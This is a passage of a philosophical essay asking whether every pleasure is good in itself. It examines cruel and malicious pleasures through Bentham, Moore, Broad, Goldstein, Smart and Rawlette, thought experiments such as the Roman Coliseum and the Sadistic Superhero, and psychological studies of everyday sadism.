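# Pleasure in cruelty and in worthless things: is all pleasure good in itself?

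## The claim that every pleasure is good in itself

Philosophical hedonists hold that all pleasure, and only pleasure, is good in itself, and that all pain, and only pain, is bad in itself. They count every kind of pleasure, not just the food, drink and sex that "hedonist" suggests in everyday speech. *Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2013) lists the pleasures of solving a problem, helping a friend and reading a novel alongside those of chocolate. Aristippus and Epicurus taught versions of the view in ancient Greece, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick built utilitarian ethics on it.

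One of the oldest objections concerns pleasures that seem to have nothing good about them, such as a torturer's enjoyment of his victim's screams or someone's deep delight in a degrading or completely pointless activity. If every pleasure is good in itself, so are these, and the torture chamber contains one good thing that it would lack if the torturer felt nothing. Many people find this very hard to accept. Hedonists usually reply that the bad things in the scene are the victim's pain and the kind of person who could enjoy it. To judge that reply, we first need to separate a few questions that are easily confused because we use the ordinary words "good" and "bad" for all of them.

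### Kinds of value

Something has instrumental value when it is good because of what it brings about or prevents. Heathwood's example is medicine, which is good only because of further things such as health. Something has intrinsic value when it is good in itself, whatever it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. If we then ask why their being pleased is good, the only answer left may be that it just is. Something has intrinsic value when its goodness needs no further explanation of this kind. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped the modern debate, proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining the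 thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good.

A thing's overall value combines its value in itself with the value of its effects, and one can be good while the other is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the example of a bite, whose pain is bad in itself but may do some good by making the victim wary of further bites. A hedonist sees cruel pleasure as the reverse case, good in itself but often terrible overall, since people who enjoy hurting others tend to go on doing it. So the claim that the world would be better off without such pleasures does not contradict hedonism.

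Philosophers also distinguish what is good for a person, which they call well-being, from what makes the world better. The two usually go together, but Heathwood notes that an undeserved benefit might improve someone's life without improving the world. The Stanford entry on intrinsic value gives the example of a villain in excellent health. His health is good for him, but one might deny that it is a good thing that he has it, or even call it a bad thing. "Every pleasure is good" can therefore mean that every pleasure is good for the person who feels it, or that every pleasure makes the world better. Someone could grant that a torturer benefits from his pleasure while denying that it makes the world any better.

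### The two halves of hedonism

Hedonism holds that all pleasure, and only pleasure, is good in itself, and there are different objections to the "all" and the "only". Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism and the Value of (at Least Some) Malicious Pleasures*, sets out the view in three parts. Fletcher prefers the term "final value", meaning value as an end or for its own sake. A "token" of pleasure is a single episode of it.

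- HP1: only tokens of pleasure or pain have final value or disvalue.
- HP2: all tokens of pleasure have final value.
- HP3: all tokens of pain have final disvalue.

The most famous objections to hedonism are objections to HP1. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user a perfectly convincing and delightful life, and most people say they would not plug in. W. D. Ross compared two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Ross thought the first was plainly better. If these arguments work, something besides pleasure matters. But someone could accept both and still think that each pleasure adds a little good of its own wherever it occurs.

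Cruel and worthless pleasures are a problem for HP2, which many philosophers who are not hedonists also accept. Pluralists, who think that several different things are good in themselves, nearly always include pleasure. William Frankena's list, one of the longest, includes life, health, knowledge, friendship, adventure and good reputation, along with "pleasures and satisfactions of all or certain kinds". The dispute is over whether it should be "all" or "certain". *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure* (LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield 2023) collects statements of the view that it should be "all", including Irwin Goldstein's. Goldstein holds that pleasure is good because it is pleasurable, and since this is true of every pleasure, he asks how any could fail to be good. A pluralist who agrees with him rejects hedonism but must still explain, as Bentham must, how the torturer's pleasure can be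 good in itself.

A hedonist who gives up HP2 can still hold that nothing is good without pleasure in it. On this view, pleasure is good only when it does not come from or aim at something bad. The Stanford entry on hedonism lists this concession among the hedonist's possible replies.

### Bentham's footnote

The starkest statement of HP2 is in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham's treatise on ethics and law. In its tenth chapter, Bentham argues that every motive is ultimately the prospect of some pleasure or of escape from some pain. He holds that pleasure is a good, in fact the only good, and that this is true of "every sort of pleasure". It follows that no motive is bad in itself. People call motives good or bad because of their effects.

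In a footnote, Bentham considers a man who acts from malice, envy or cruelty and enjoys the thought of his adversary's pain. "Even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good," he writes, and until bad consequences follow, "it is as good as any other that is not more intense".

He admits that the pleasure may be faint or short and that it is bound to be "impure", his term for a pleasure that pain is likely to follow. None of these faults depends on what the pleasure is about. He claims in the footnote both that cruel pleasure has some positive value and that it has exactly as much as an innocent pleasure of the same strength. A reader could accept the first claim but not the second.

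None of this commits a hedonist to approving of cruelty, Fletcher insists, because hedonism is a theory of what is good and doesn't by itself imply anything about which acts are right. Suppose X could either play football with Y or torture Y, and would enjoy the torture so much that it would produce more net pleasure than the football. The hedonist has to call the torture outcome better. But concluding that X should torture Y requires a further premise, that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. That premise comes from act-consequentialism, which a hedonist can reject. Fletcher gives the example of combining hedonism with Nozick's theory of rights, which forbids some acts however much good they would do, and this combination is unusual but coherent.

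Bentham, though, was a utilitarian, so he did not hold this combination of views. For a utilitarian hedonist, the torturer's enjoyment counts in favour of the torture, but normally far too little to outweigh the victim's agony and the harm still to come.

### What the feeling is, and what it is about

With the phrase "taken by itself", Bentham assumes that we can consider the pleasure apart from the situation in which it occurs. Whether that is possible depends on what pleasure is.

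On the felt-quality theory, pleasure is a way experiences feel. Moore held this view and many hedonists still do. The standard worry is that pleasures do not seem to feel alike. Sidgwick compared refined intellectual pleasures with coarse bodily ones and reported that he could find no quality common to them all. Fred Feldman, a contemporary defender of hedonism, describes a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of salt air and the warmth on his skin, though the two have nothing in common as sensations. Eden Lin defends the theory by replying that the smell and the warmth are only parts of the two pleasures, and that each has a further part, its pleasantness, which is the same in both. Heathwood also objects that if the supposed feeling of pleasure did not appeal to a creature at all, it would be odd to say that the creature was enjoying itself.

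According to the attitudinal theory, pleasure consists in or depends on a favourable attitude towards something. For Feldman, the basic attitude is being pleased that something is the case, and a pleasant sensation is one that a person is pleased to be having. For Heathwood, to take pleasure in something is to want it to be so and, at the same time, to believe that it is.

If the felt-quality theory is right, the torturer's experience contains an awareness of the victim's pain and also a pleasant feeling that a string quartet might equally have given him. We can separate the two, at least in thought, so we can condemn the awareness and judge the feeling separately, as Bentham does. On Feldman's theory, the torturer is pleased that his victim is suffering, and no one can be pleased without being pleased about something. We can imagine him pleased about something else instead, but we can't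 examine his pleasure without any object.

An attitudinal hedonist may still say that only the strength and length of the attitude matter for its value. But this claim now needs defending, since a critic can answer that what is being evaluated is itself the welcoming of someone's pain. (A later section covers theories on which the object does alter the value of the pleasure.) *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) instead locates what is good for a person in the object of the pleasure. Applied to cruelty, that would make the victim's suffering itself good for the torturer, which is if anything harder to accept than the claim in Bentham's footnote.

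### Denying that the value is intrinsic

A philosopher can also deny that pleasure has intrinsic value without appealing to cases of cruelty. In *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, Broi (2026) distinguishes two objections. Critics may deny that every pleasure has value; Broi's examples are pleasure in others' suffering and pleasures too superficial to be worth anything. Or they may grant that every pleasure has value, and even that it must, but deny that the value is intrinsic. Broi uses "intrinsic" strictly, for value that a thing has because of its own nature alone. A rare stamp's value is not intrinsic in this sense, because it depends on how few other stamps like it exist.

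Broi pursues the second line, arguing that pleasure is by its nature something the person feeling it wants. If nothing else in its nature accounts for its value, then the value comes from the wanting, much as a friend's value to us depends on our trust and affection. Earlier versions of this argument relied on the attitudinal theory, so felt-quality theorists could dismiss them. Broi's version allows pleasure to have a felt quality, but assumes that this quality reduces to a physical or functional state that essentially moves people to seek or prolong the pleasure. Anyone who wants to hold that pleasure's value is strictly intrinsic must then deny that the feeling reduces to any such state, which Broi thinks may be the best remaining option.

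Even if the argument succeeds, it applies equally to the pleasure of a massage and the pleasure of torturing someone. Neither would be intrinsically valuable, but both would still be valuable, and Bentham could restate his footnote almost unchanged. Anyone who denies that pleasure in cruelty is good therefore needs a separate argument.

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield think such cases show that no pleasure is good in itself. They borrow Christine Korsgaard's principle that whatever is good in itself is good in all circumstances. They then describe an assassin who enjoys the difficulty of a long shot as a climber enjoys a hard route. His pleasure makes the act morally worse, so they conclude that pleasure is not good in all circumstances and therefore never good in itself. The weak step is inferring that the pleasure has no value because it makes the act worse, since a judgement about the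 act is not a judgement about the pleasure. Even if that step holds, the conclusion about all pleasure follows only on a strict reading of "intrinsic", on which a thing's intrinsic value cannot vary with its circumstances. Some philosophers allow it to vary, and for them the assassin's bad pleasure has no bearing on whether pleasure in music is good in itself.

The strict reading also creates a problem for critics. If the torturer and the concert-goer have exactly the same feeling, and value depends only on what the feeling is like, their pleasures must be equally good. A critic who rates only the cruel pleasure lower has to hold either that the object is part of the pleasure or that the pleasure's value can depend on circumstances.

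### What a counterexample could show

Take a cruel pleasure and an innocent one, equally intense and equally long, and write V(c) and V(i) for their intrinsic values. Bentham's position is that V(c) = V(i) > 0. A critic might hold any of the following:

- the cruel pleasure is good, but less good than its equal: 0 < V(c) < V(i);
- it has no value: V(c) = 0;
- it is positively bad: V(c) < 0.

To show that the cruel pleasure is less good than the innocent one, we need only compare the two, leaving aside the victim's pain and all the consequences, and find the innocent one better. That would refute Bentham's claim of equality but not HP2, since a less good pleasure can still be good. Mill argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Fletcher defends such a view as consistent, because it can rank the pleasure of reading Plato above an equal pleasure from skimming stones without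 giving any value to reading that nobody enjoys.

To show that the pleasure is worthless, the critic needs a different comparison, between the cruel scene with the pleasure and the same scene without it, and must find that the pleasure makes no difference to the scene's value. This is hard to judge, because a small good looks much like no good next to a torture victim's agony.

To show that a pleasure is positively bad, one must show that the scene is worse with the pleasure in it, other things equal. Even that may not be enough. Moore, whose argument about cruelty comes in the next section, held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. If he was right, adding something good could make a bad situation worse.

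The three views differ on what happens if the torturer enjoys himself twice as much while everything else, including what the victim knows, stays the same. If cruel pleasure is merely less good than other pleasure, things get slightly better. If it is worthless, they are no better or worse, and if it is bad, they get worse. The question has to be asked separately about the torturer's well-being and about the world, since the answers may differ.

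## The objection from pleasure in cruelty

Bentham wrote that a cruel man's pleasure is good "taken by itself", but he did not explain how to consider it by itself. Moore's method of isolation, which is to imagine a thing existing entirely alone, was a way to do this, and Moore thought it showed that cruelty is among the greatest possible evils.

### Moore's method of isolation

In his chapter on hedonism in *Principia Ethica*, Moore says the only safe way to find out what something is worth in itself is to consider it in isolation, and he uses this method against Sidgwick. Sidgwick had argued that the other things people prize seem worth nothing once we set aside the consciousness that comes with them, and he took this to support the view that happiness is the only ultimate good. Moore complains that Sidgwick considered these things apart from consciousness but forgot to consider consciousness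 of pleasure by itself. Moore thinks that being conscious of pleasure and nothing else, not even of being conscious, would not be a very good state of affairs, however much pleasure there was.

A later chapter, Moore's *The Ideal*, gives two reasons for going to this trouble. People tend to suppose that whatever they cannot do without must be good in itself, when it may be only a means. And once they decide that one part of a good thing is worthless on its own, they attribute all the value to the other part. Moore rejects that inference because of his view about wholes and parts, which a later section discusses. We may find an enjoyment much better, or in some cases much worse, than the pleasure it contains would be on its own.

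### A universe of cruel minds

Moore gives cruelty and lust as examples of enjoyments that are much worse than the pleasure they contain. He thinks cruelty consists in enjoying other people's pain, sometimes with an added delight in the bodily signs of agony. He asks us to imagine a universe that contains only minds absorbed in the worst form of cruelty, with no hope that any of them will ever notice or care about anything else. He believes we can't avoid judging that universe to be far worse than no universe at all. Since nothing better exists there for the cruelty to damage, he concludes that it is bad in itself and not only as a means.

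A hedonist will suspect that we are reacting to the victims' pain, which is bad on anyone's view. Moore anticipated this and gave two answers. First, he says things get worse if the pain stays the same but someone takes more delight in contemplating it, which a reaction to the pain alone could not explain. Second, he finds cruelty just as odious when the pain is imaginary. Moore also thinks cruelty is worse if the cruel man knows that what he is enjoying is evil, and worse too if he mistakenly believes it to be good.

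The answer about increasing delight is the important one. Comparing the cruel minds with an empty universe shows at most that their whole state of mind is bad, and a hedonist could look for something in it other than the pleasure to blame. But if the man's pleasure doubles while the pain stays the same, Bentham has to say that the world has improved. Moore says that it has become worse, and only the amount of the man's pleasure has changed.

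Even so, Moore does not quite say that the pleasant feeling is bad. He thinks that cruelty contains the same emotion as the love of good and beautiful things, directed at the wrong object. He allows that this emotion might be a slight good, in which case cruelty would be a "mixed evil", a bad whole with something good in it. But he is not sure that an emotion "completely isolated from its object" has any value, and he is sure that it does not have much.

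When Bentham and Moore consider cruelty by itself, both set aside the victim and the consequences, but Bentham also sets aside what the pleasure is about, while Moore keeps the cruel man's awareness of pain. If Moore removed that awareness too, he would be left with a feeling that he thinks is worth little or nothing, and he gives no reason to call it bad. Someone could therefore agree with everything he writes about cruelty, and give up hedonism as a result, while still believing that every pleasure has a little good in it.

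Moore holds that adding pleasure to a cruel or hateful state of mind always makes the whole worse, and that adding pain makes the whole better, unless the pain is so intense that its own badness outweighs the improvement. He points out that this would vindicate "vindictive punishment", hurting people because their state of mind is bad. Many people who share his reaction to the delighted torturer would balk at that. They could accept his claim about pleasure and reject his claim about pain, but he presents the two as parallel, so anyone who thinks he is plainly wrong about one has some reason to trust him less about the other.

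### Broad on malice

C. D. Broad, a younger Cambridge philosopher, made a similar argument in which the bad whole cannot contain a good part. In *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, Broad (1930) holds that a pleasure is any experience that has the quality of pleasantness, so both the smell of a rose and a hope can be pleasures. Pleasures are therefore not a separate class of mental events, and listing them as one, he remarks, would be like dividing human beings into "men, women, and blondes".

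On this account, a hedonist like Sidgwick claims that only the pleasantness or painfulness of an experience affects its intrinsic value. One clear exception would refute this claim, and Broad offers malice, by which he means taking pleasure in the thought of another man's undeserved misfortunes. He finds it perfectly plain that this state of mind is bad "not merely in spite of, but because of, its pleasantness", and that it gets worse as the pleasure gets more intense. He grants that malice tends to increase human misery, but he thinks we would condemn it even if we were quite sure it would have no effects.

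For Broad, the badness of the experience depends on the combination of its pleasantness and the thought of someone's misfortune. Pleasantness alone can't make it bad, since many pleasant states are good. Nor can the thought of someone's undeserved misfortune, since there is nothing bad about thinking of that with sorrow. (The printed text has "undeserved happiness" here, but the argument only makes sense if Broad meant misfortune.) Moore could describe the pleasure as a slight good within a larger evil, but Broad recognises only one experience, which is both pleasant and about another man's misfortune, and that experience is bad. If Broad is right, at least one token of pleasure, in Fletcher's sense, has no positive value of its own.

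A hedonist might answer that the pleasantness is still good, whatever else the experience contains. Broad replies that nobody can check this by inspection, because no experience is merely pleasant, just as nothing can be black without also having some shape and size. Even if the hedonist took the other features of experiences one at a time and showed that value doesn't require any particular one, it wouldn't follow that pleasantness is enough without any of them. Similarly, a round thing doesn't need any particular area, but it must have some area. This is also a problem for Moore, since his test of bare pleasure requires imagining what Broad considers impossible.

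Neither philosopher argues for the judgement that more delight in someone's pain makes things worse. Broad says that each person must decide such matters by direct inspection. Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher writing in 1913, did so and reached the same judgement. According to Skelton's encyclopedia entry *Rashdall, Hastings*, he held that we think bad pleasures bad even when they threaten no ill effects, so a hedonist can at best challenge the intuition. Most hedonists do this by attributing the intuition to the harm and bad character that normally accompany cruelty, a reply the next section examines. The agreement of three philosophers is some evidence for the judgement, but Bentham reached the opposite verdict on the same kind of case.

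### A hundred and one spectators

In another version of the objection, an audience enjoys the cruelty. Sandel, in *Justice*, describes an ecstatic crowd in the Roman Coliseum watching a lion maul a Christian to death. He asks on what grounds a utilitarian could condemn the show if the crowd is big enough for its pleasure to outweigh the Christian's agony.

Suppose the victim's suffering has a value of −100, each spectator's pleasure has a value of +1, and the show has no other effects, such as making spectators more violent. With n spectators, the total value is n − 100, which is positive if there are at least 101 of them. If the alternative is an empty arena with a value of 0, a utilitarian hedonist has to say that the show should go ahead once there are 101 spectators.

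This objection is about totals, and its conclusion doesn't follow just from the claim that each spectator's pleasure is good. We also have to assume that one person's pain and other people's pleasures belong on a single scale, where small amounts add up without limit, and that the right act is always the one with the highest total. A critic can reject either assumption without taking a position on whether cruel pleasure is good.

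John Rawls rejected adding up pleasures and pains across different people. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an online article, quotes his charge that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it extends to a whole society the kind of choice that one man makes within his own life. A hedonist could instead let the pleasures count for less as the crowd grows. Suppose each further spectator adds 2 per cent less to the value of the outcome than the one before, so that the first adds 1, the second 0.98 and the third about 0.96. However many people come, the crowd then adds less than 50, and the total never rises above −50. This view is odd, since the thousandth spectator enjoys the show as much as the first, but it is consistent. It allows that every spectator's pleasure is good while holding that the show is never worth putting on. A hedonist can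 also reject the assumption about right action by adopting Nozick's theory of rights, and so forbid the show even if it would produce the better outcome. Sandel himself treats the Coliseum example as an issue of individual rights.

He then gives a case with the same structure but no cruel pleasure. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walked Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one neglected child, locked in a basement. The citizens enjoy their festivals, friendships and good harvests, not the child's misery. But if the child's life is worth −100 and each citizen gains 1, the sums are the same as in the Coliseum case. A utilitarian who gave cruel pleasures no weight would therefore avoid the Coliseum objection but still face the one from Omelas.

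The same dispute about adding up benefits and harms across people arises even where no one feels pleasure. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the utilitarian side, that the specks are worse.

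Someone might find the Coliseum more disturbing than Omelas even when the numbers are the same, and we could learn something about cruel pleasure from that difference. But we can investigate it using cases that don't involve a crowd.

### The Sadistic Superhero

With one spectator the total is −99, and nobody is tempted to call the torture justified. But the hedonist still has to say that the spectator's pleasure makes the scene slightly less bad, since −99 is better than −100. Many critics find this objectionable in itself. Upton writes in *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2009) that, for a utilitarian, it seems even sadistic pleasures must contribute to human happiness and so morally offset the victim's suffering. Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, thinks the usual examples include crowds only to make this point vivid. The objection is to giving the pleasure any positive value at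 all, so the hedonist can't answer it by pointing out that the victim's agony is far greater.

One of Law's examples is a gang rape. The rape would be wrong on any realistic sum of pleasure and pain, but each additional rapist's pleasure raises the total very slightly, whereas the rape seems to us worse the more men take part. The example is flawed because each additional man also hurts the victim and commits a further crime. A utilitarian will count the added hurt, and so can agree that the rape gets worse.

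The other example avoids that problem. The Sadistic Superhero brings villains to justice and never inflicts more suffering than he must, but unlike most superheroes he enjoys inflicting it. Law compares his world with one that is the same except that the hero is not a sadist. Both worlds contain the same good and the same suffering, but the sadist's world also contains his extra pleasure. If that pleasure is a benefit to him, Law argues, the utilitarian must prefer the sadist's world, which seems wrong.

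None of the assumptions behind the Coliseum case are needed here. Everyone in the sadist's world is at least as well off as in the other, so we never have to weigh one person's pleasure against another's pain. The hero does the same things in both worlds, so the question of which act is right does not come up. All that remains in dispute is whether p is greater than zero. (One could still say that the hero is better off for his pleasure but that the world is not. Law himself goes on to argue that sadists do benefit, which a later section discusses. Playford (2018), in *No, It Isn't*, rejects that conclusion but grants that Law's criticism of hedonistic utilitarianism may have some weight.)

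But the people who suffer in this case are villains. Broad defined malice as pleasure in *undeserved* misfortune, and readers who think the villains deserved it may not much mind the hero's satisfaction. We can avoid this problem by replacing the hero with a dentist who is as gentle as any other but privately enjoys it when his patients wince.

A harder problem is that the two worlds differ in more than pleasure. Only one contains a sadist, so we may prefer the ordinary hero's world only because of his character. To test the pleasure alone, we would have to keep the sadist and take away his enjoyment.

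### Switching the pleasure off

Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) proposes almost exactly this in a blog post, *Conscientious Sadism*. He imagines a population of sadists enjoying the torture of an innocent person, and supposes that we can temporarily disable the pleasure centres in their brains while the torture is going on. Doing so changes neither the victim's suffering nor how sadistic the sadists are. In the numbers used above, the total falls by 1 for each sadist we do this to, so a hedonist has to call the intervention bad, whereas Chappell is inclined to call it good.

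Chappell changes his mind if the sadists are conscientious utilitarians. These sadists would rather have the same pleasure without anyone suffering, and each would accept being tortured if it produced more net pleasure for the others. Neither is possible, and their only alternative is for the whole population to feel neither pleasure nor pain. Chappell thinks it would be bad to switch off these sadists' pleasure, which makes him suspect that his original objection was to the malice.

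He then distinguishes two kinds of conscientious sadist. The first kind want pleasure, and the sight of suffering happens to trigger it. The second kind want people to suffer for its own sake, but hold back out of duty unless the torture will produce more pleasure than pain. The first kind seem to him good-willed, and perhaps not really sadists, because suffering only causes their pleasure and is not what they take pleasure in. The second kind still have a bad desire, and he finds it plausible that satisfying it has no value. On a felt-quality theory, though, both kinds could be having the same feeling. Chappell considers whether the raw feeling might still be good apart from the ill will, but is not sure that the two can be separated.

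One reader did not share his reactions, and commented that disabling the conscientious sadists' pleasure would also be good, and even obligatory, other things being equal. The same reader thought that these sadists were guilty and deserved punishment, provided they could be blamed at all. This points to a flaw in the test, because switching off someone's pleasure is something we do to them, and we might approve of it as a penalty. It may be better to ask whether we would be glad or sorry to learn that the sadists' pleasure centres had failed by accident, without the sadists knowing and with the victim no better off. Anyone who would still be glad, and not because the sadists had got what they deserved, thinks that the pleasure made the scene worse.

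## The reply that the badness lies in effects and character

Hedonists say that anyone who would be glad to hear that the sadists' pleasure centres had failed could easily mistake a reaction to the harm, or to the sadists' character, for a reaction to their pleasure. The reply from effects extends to cruelty an argument from Plato's *Protagoras*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Socrates argues there that people condemn the pleasures of food, drink and sex only because these pleasures bring pain later or deprive us of other pleasures.

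### Four entries in the account

Rawlette gives a recent version in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, which summarises her book-length defence of hedonism. She compares a torturer's pleasure with the pleasure of nursing an injured bird back to health, and supposes that the two feel equally good. Since she thinks pleasure is good purely because of how it feels, she concludes that they have equal intrinsic value. But she calls the torturer's disposition to enjoy other people's suffering one of the worst traits a person could have, because it sets his interests completely against everyone else's. She says that the goodness of his pleasure is "swamped" but still there.

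We can write this out as an account, with invented figures:

| Entry | Torturer | Bird-rescuer |
|---|---|---|
| The pleasure itself | +10 | +10 |
| What the victim or the bird feels at the time | −100 | +20 |
| Later effects of this episode | −50 | +5 |
| What the disposition leads to on other occasions | −200 | +40 |
| Total | −340 | +75 |

To a hedonist, a character trait is neither a pleasure nor a pain, so it can be good or bad only through its effects, as Bentham held of motives. The −200 in the last entry therefore consists of other people's pains, and a hedonist can't add a further sum for the nastiness of the trait. A pluralist can add one if he thinks that delight in suffering is a vice and bad in itself, even in someone who never gets the chance to hurt anybody. So a hedonist and a pluralist mean different things when they say that the badness lies in the torturer's character.

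Most of the −340 also has little to do with the pleasure. The torturer's disposition produces his pleasure, and if he felt none this time, his victim would be in just as much pain and he would be just as dangerous. Only the first entry would change, unless enjoying the torture makes him more likely to do it again. So the account explains why the torturer's scene is so much worse than the rescuer's, but the critics were asking whether the torturer's scene is better with his pleasure or without it.

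Fletcher compares two cases in which X tortures Y, and Y's pain is −100 in both. In the first, X feels nothing. In the second, X gets 50 units of pleasure, which Y can't detect. A hedonist has to prefer the second case, which totals −50, to the first. Fletcher thinks this is less counterintuitive once we notice what else has been influencing us. Torture is wrong, but it is equally wrong in both cases. It is also bad that some people are capable of enjoying torture. And in the usual examples the victim's pain serves no purpose, which makes the scene seem worse. Fletcher accepts that some readers will remain unconvinced.

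Rawlette also argues that the pleasure could not fail to be good, because "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" mean the same thing. On her view, we can still truly say that not everything pleasant is good, since we may mean that some pleasures are bad overall or are signs of a bad disposition. But she thinks we can't coherently say that pleasant feelings are "intrinsically bad in every way". Broad blamed the combination of pleasantness with its object and never made that claim. He could agree that pleasantness is a good feature of most experiences that have it. Rawlette rules out his view only by defining intrinsic goodness as a matter of how an experience feels, which is the point in dispute.

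### How a harmful trait comes to seem bad in itself

If the pleasure is good, we need to explain why so many careful people have felt sure it is bad. J. J. C. Smart offered an explanation in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Suppose that, as children, we had been given an electric shock every time we tasted cheese. We would grow up finding cheese immediately disgusting, without thinking of the shocks. Smart thinks we recoil from sadists for a similar reason. In our world sadists invariably do harm, and we have learned to dislike sadism without thinking about its effects.

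He adds that language makes the mistake hard to spot, because when we call something bad, we don't usually say whether we dislike the thing itself or its effects. We get practice at telling these dislikes apart when a state of mind is sometimes useful and sometimes harmful, but not when it almost always does harm. Fletcher describes the mistake in steps. We first think the trait bad for its effects, then come to think it bad in itself, and finally think the pleasure that goes with it bad in itself too.

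If Smart is right about how we came to judge that cruel pleasure is bad in itself, the judgement might still be true. But his explanation removes a reason for trusting it, since we would make the same judgement even if it were false. A similar explanation fits pain. Pain nearly always comes with injury or illness, so perhaps we have confused our dislike of being injured with a belief that pain is bad in itself. No hedonist will accept that. Rawlette would reply that we know the badness of pain directly, by feeling it, whereas we usually judge the torturer's pleasure from outside. That difference is real, but the hedonist's case then depends on trusting what we learn from feeling over what we conclude by reflecting on a scene.

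Smart's mechanism should also make other reliably harmful things seem bad in themselves, and it often doesn't. Smallpox did great harm, yet people readily accept that the virus was bad only because of what it did to people. A heroin user's high is a closer comparison because it is a pleasure. Many people who dread the drug still grant that the high is good while it lasts and that the trouble is what follows. They accept Socrates' diagnosis for the heroin user but reject it for the torturer. A defender of Smart could reply that harm to others conditions us more strongly than harm to oneself, but would need evidence for that.

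Smart did not much mind whether he won the argument. He thought sadism always has enough bad effects to justify abhorring it in practice, so people who disagree about its intrinsic value will hardly ever disagree about what to do.

### Goldstein on undeserved pleasure

Irwin Goldstein, who asked how any pleasure could fail to be good, objected much more strongly to the idea of exceptions. In *Pleasure and pain* (1989), he calls the common belief in them a mistake. He had already answered Broad in his doctoral thesis, *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion* (1979), with an argument that does not depend on effects.

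Goldstein defines a pleasant experience as one whose quality gives us some reason to want it. On this definition every pleasant experience is good in that respect, though there may be much stronger reasons against having it. A man who takes malicious pleasure in someone's undeserved misfortune evidently welcomes it, and Goldstein argues that wanting such misfortune is bad whether or not any pleasure comes with it. He says it would be evil of him to desire his own son's unnatural death, even if the thought gave him no pleasure.

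So far this only shifts the blame from the pleasure to the desire, and Broad could answer that malice gets worse as the pleasure increases even if the desire stays the same. Goldstein replies that the malicious man deserves to be punished for his wicked thoughts but benefits from them instead, which Goldstein calls a double dose of injustice. He compares this to the public's annoyance when men convicted over Watergate later made money from lectures and memoirs. The more the malicious man enjoys himself, the more he gains that he has no right to, and the pleasure can only be a gain if it is good. Similarly, we punish people with fines, confinement and pain rather than delicious meals because punishment has to be something bad.

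This is a better answer to Moore and Broad than the one from effects, because someone who gives it can agree with them that more delight can make things worse and still call the delight good. It has two weaknesses. First, an undeserved benefit only has to be good for the person who gets it. Goldstein concludes that the pleasure "has positive value to the pleased person", and a critic who thinks the torturer benefits while the world doesn't can accept every step of his argument. Second, if it is bad in itself that a wicked man should profit, then something other than pain is bad in itself, which hedonists deny. Goldstein can accept this, since he allows that knowledge, love and justice may be intrinsically good too. Bentham and Smart can't, so they have to explain the badness by its effects, and whether cruel enjoyment really has the effects they attribute to it is a factual question.

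### Does enjoying cruelty lead to harm?

Psychologists have recently begun to study pleasure in cruelty in the laboratory. Because they can't let participants torture people, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) used pill bugs in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. They asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, but the grinder still made a convincing crunching sound.

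Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill, and about as many chose to help. The students had also filled in a questionnaire about enjoying hurting others, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". The odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score, after controlling for gender, fear of bugs and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Among high scorers, those who killed reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't, while among low scorers killing made no difference to reported pleasure. This is suggestive, but the sample is small, the students chose their own jobs, and the main result was not statistically significant without controlling for gender and fear of bugs.

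In a second experiment by Buckels and colleagues, another 71 students played a reaction game in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The supposed opponent never chose to blast back. When blasting took no extra work, students high in sadism or psychopathy gave stronger blasts. When students first had to count letters in pages of nonsense text, only sadism predicted who would do this to earn a blast. That result was marginal (p = .08) once the researchers controlled for the other traits. If it holds up, this finding is more telling than the first, because it suggests that some people will put up with boredom for the chance to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them.

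*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) had far more participants, 2,255 across eight studies. People who scored higher on sadism were more aggressive towards both innocent targets and people who had provoked them, and they felt better while doing it. This pleasure statistically accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression. According to Chester's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants in some studies chose how loudly and for how long to blast someone with noise, and in another they chose how much hot sauce to give a person who hated spicy food. In one study the researchers told half the participants that the noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only slightly annoying. Sadistic participants enjoyed themselves more than others did if they believed the victim had suffered,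 but less than others did if they thought the noise had done no harm.

The sadists had more negative feelings afterwards, such as sadness and anger. Their pleasure was therefore impure in Bentham's sense, and a hedonist can count the low mood as a further bad effect. Chester compares this mood to a hangover and conjectures that sadists may look for another victim to relieve it.

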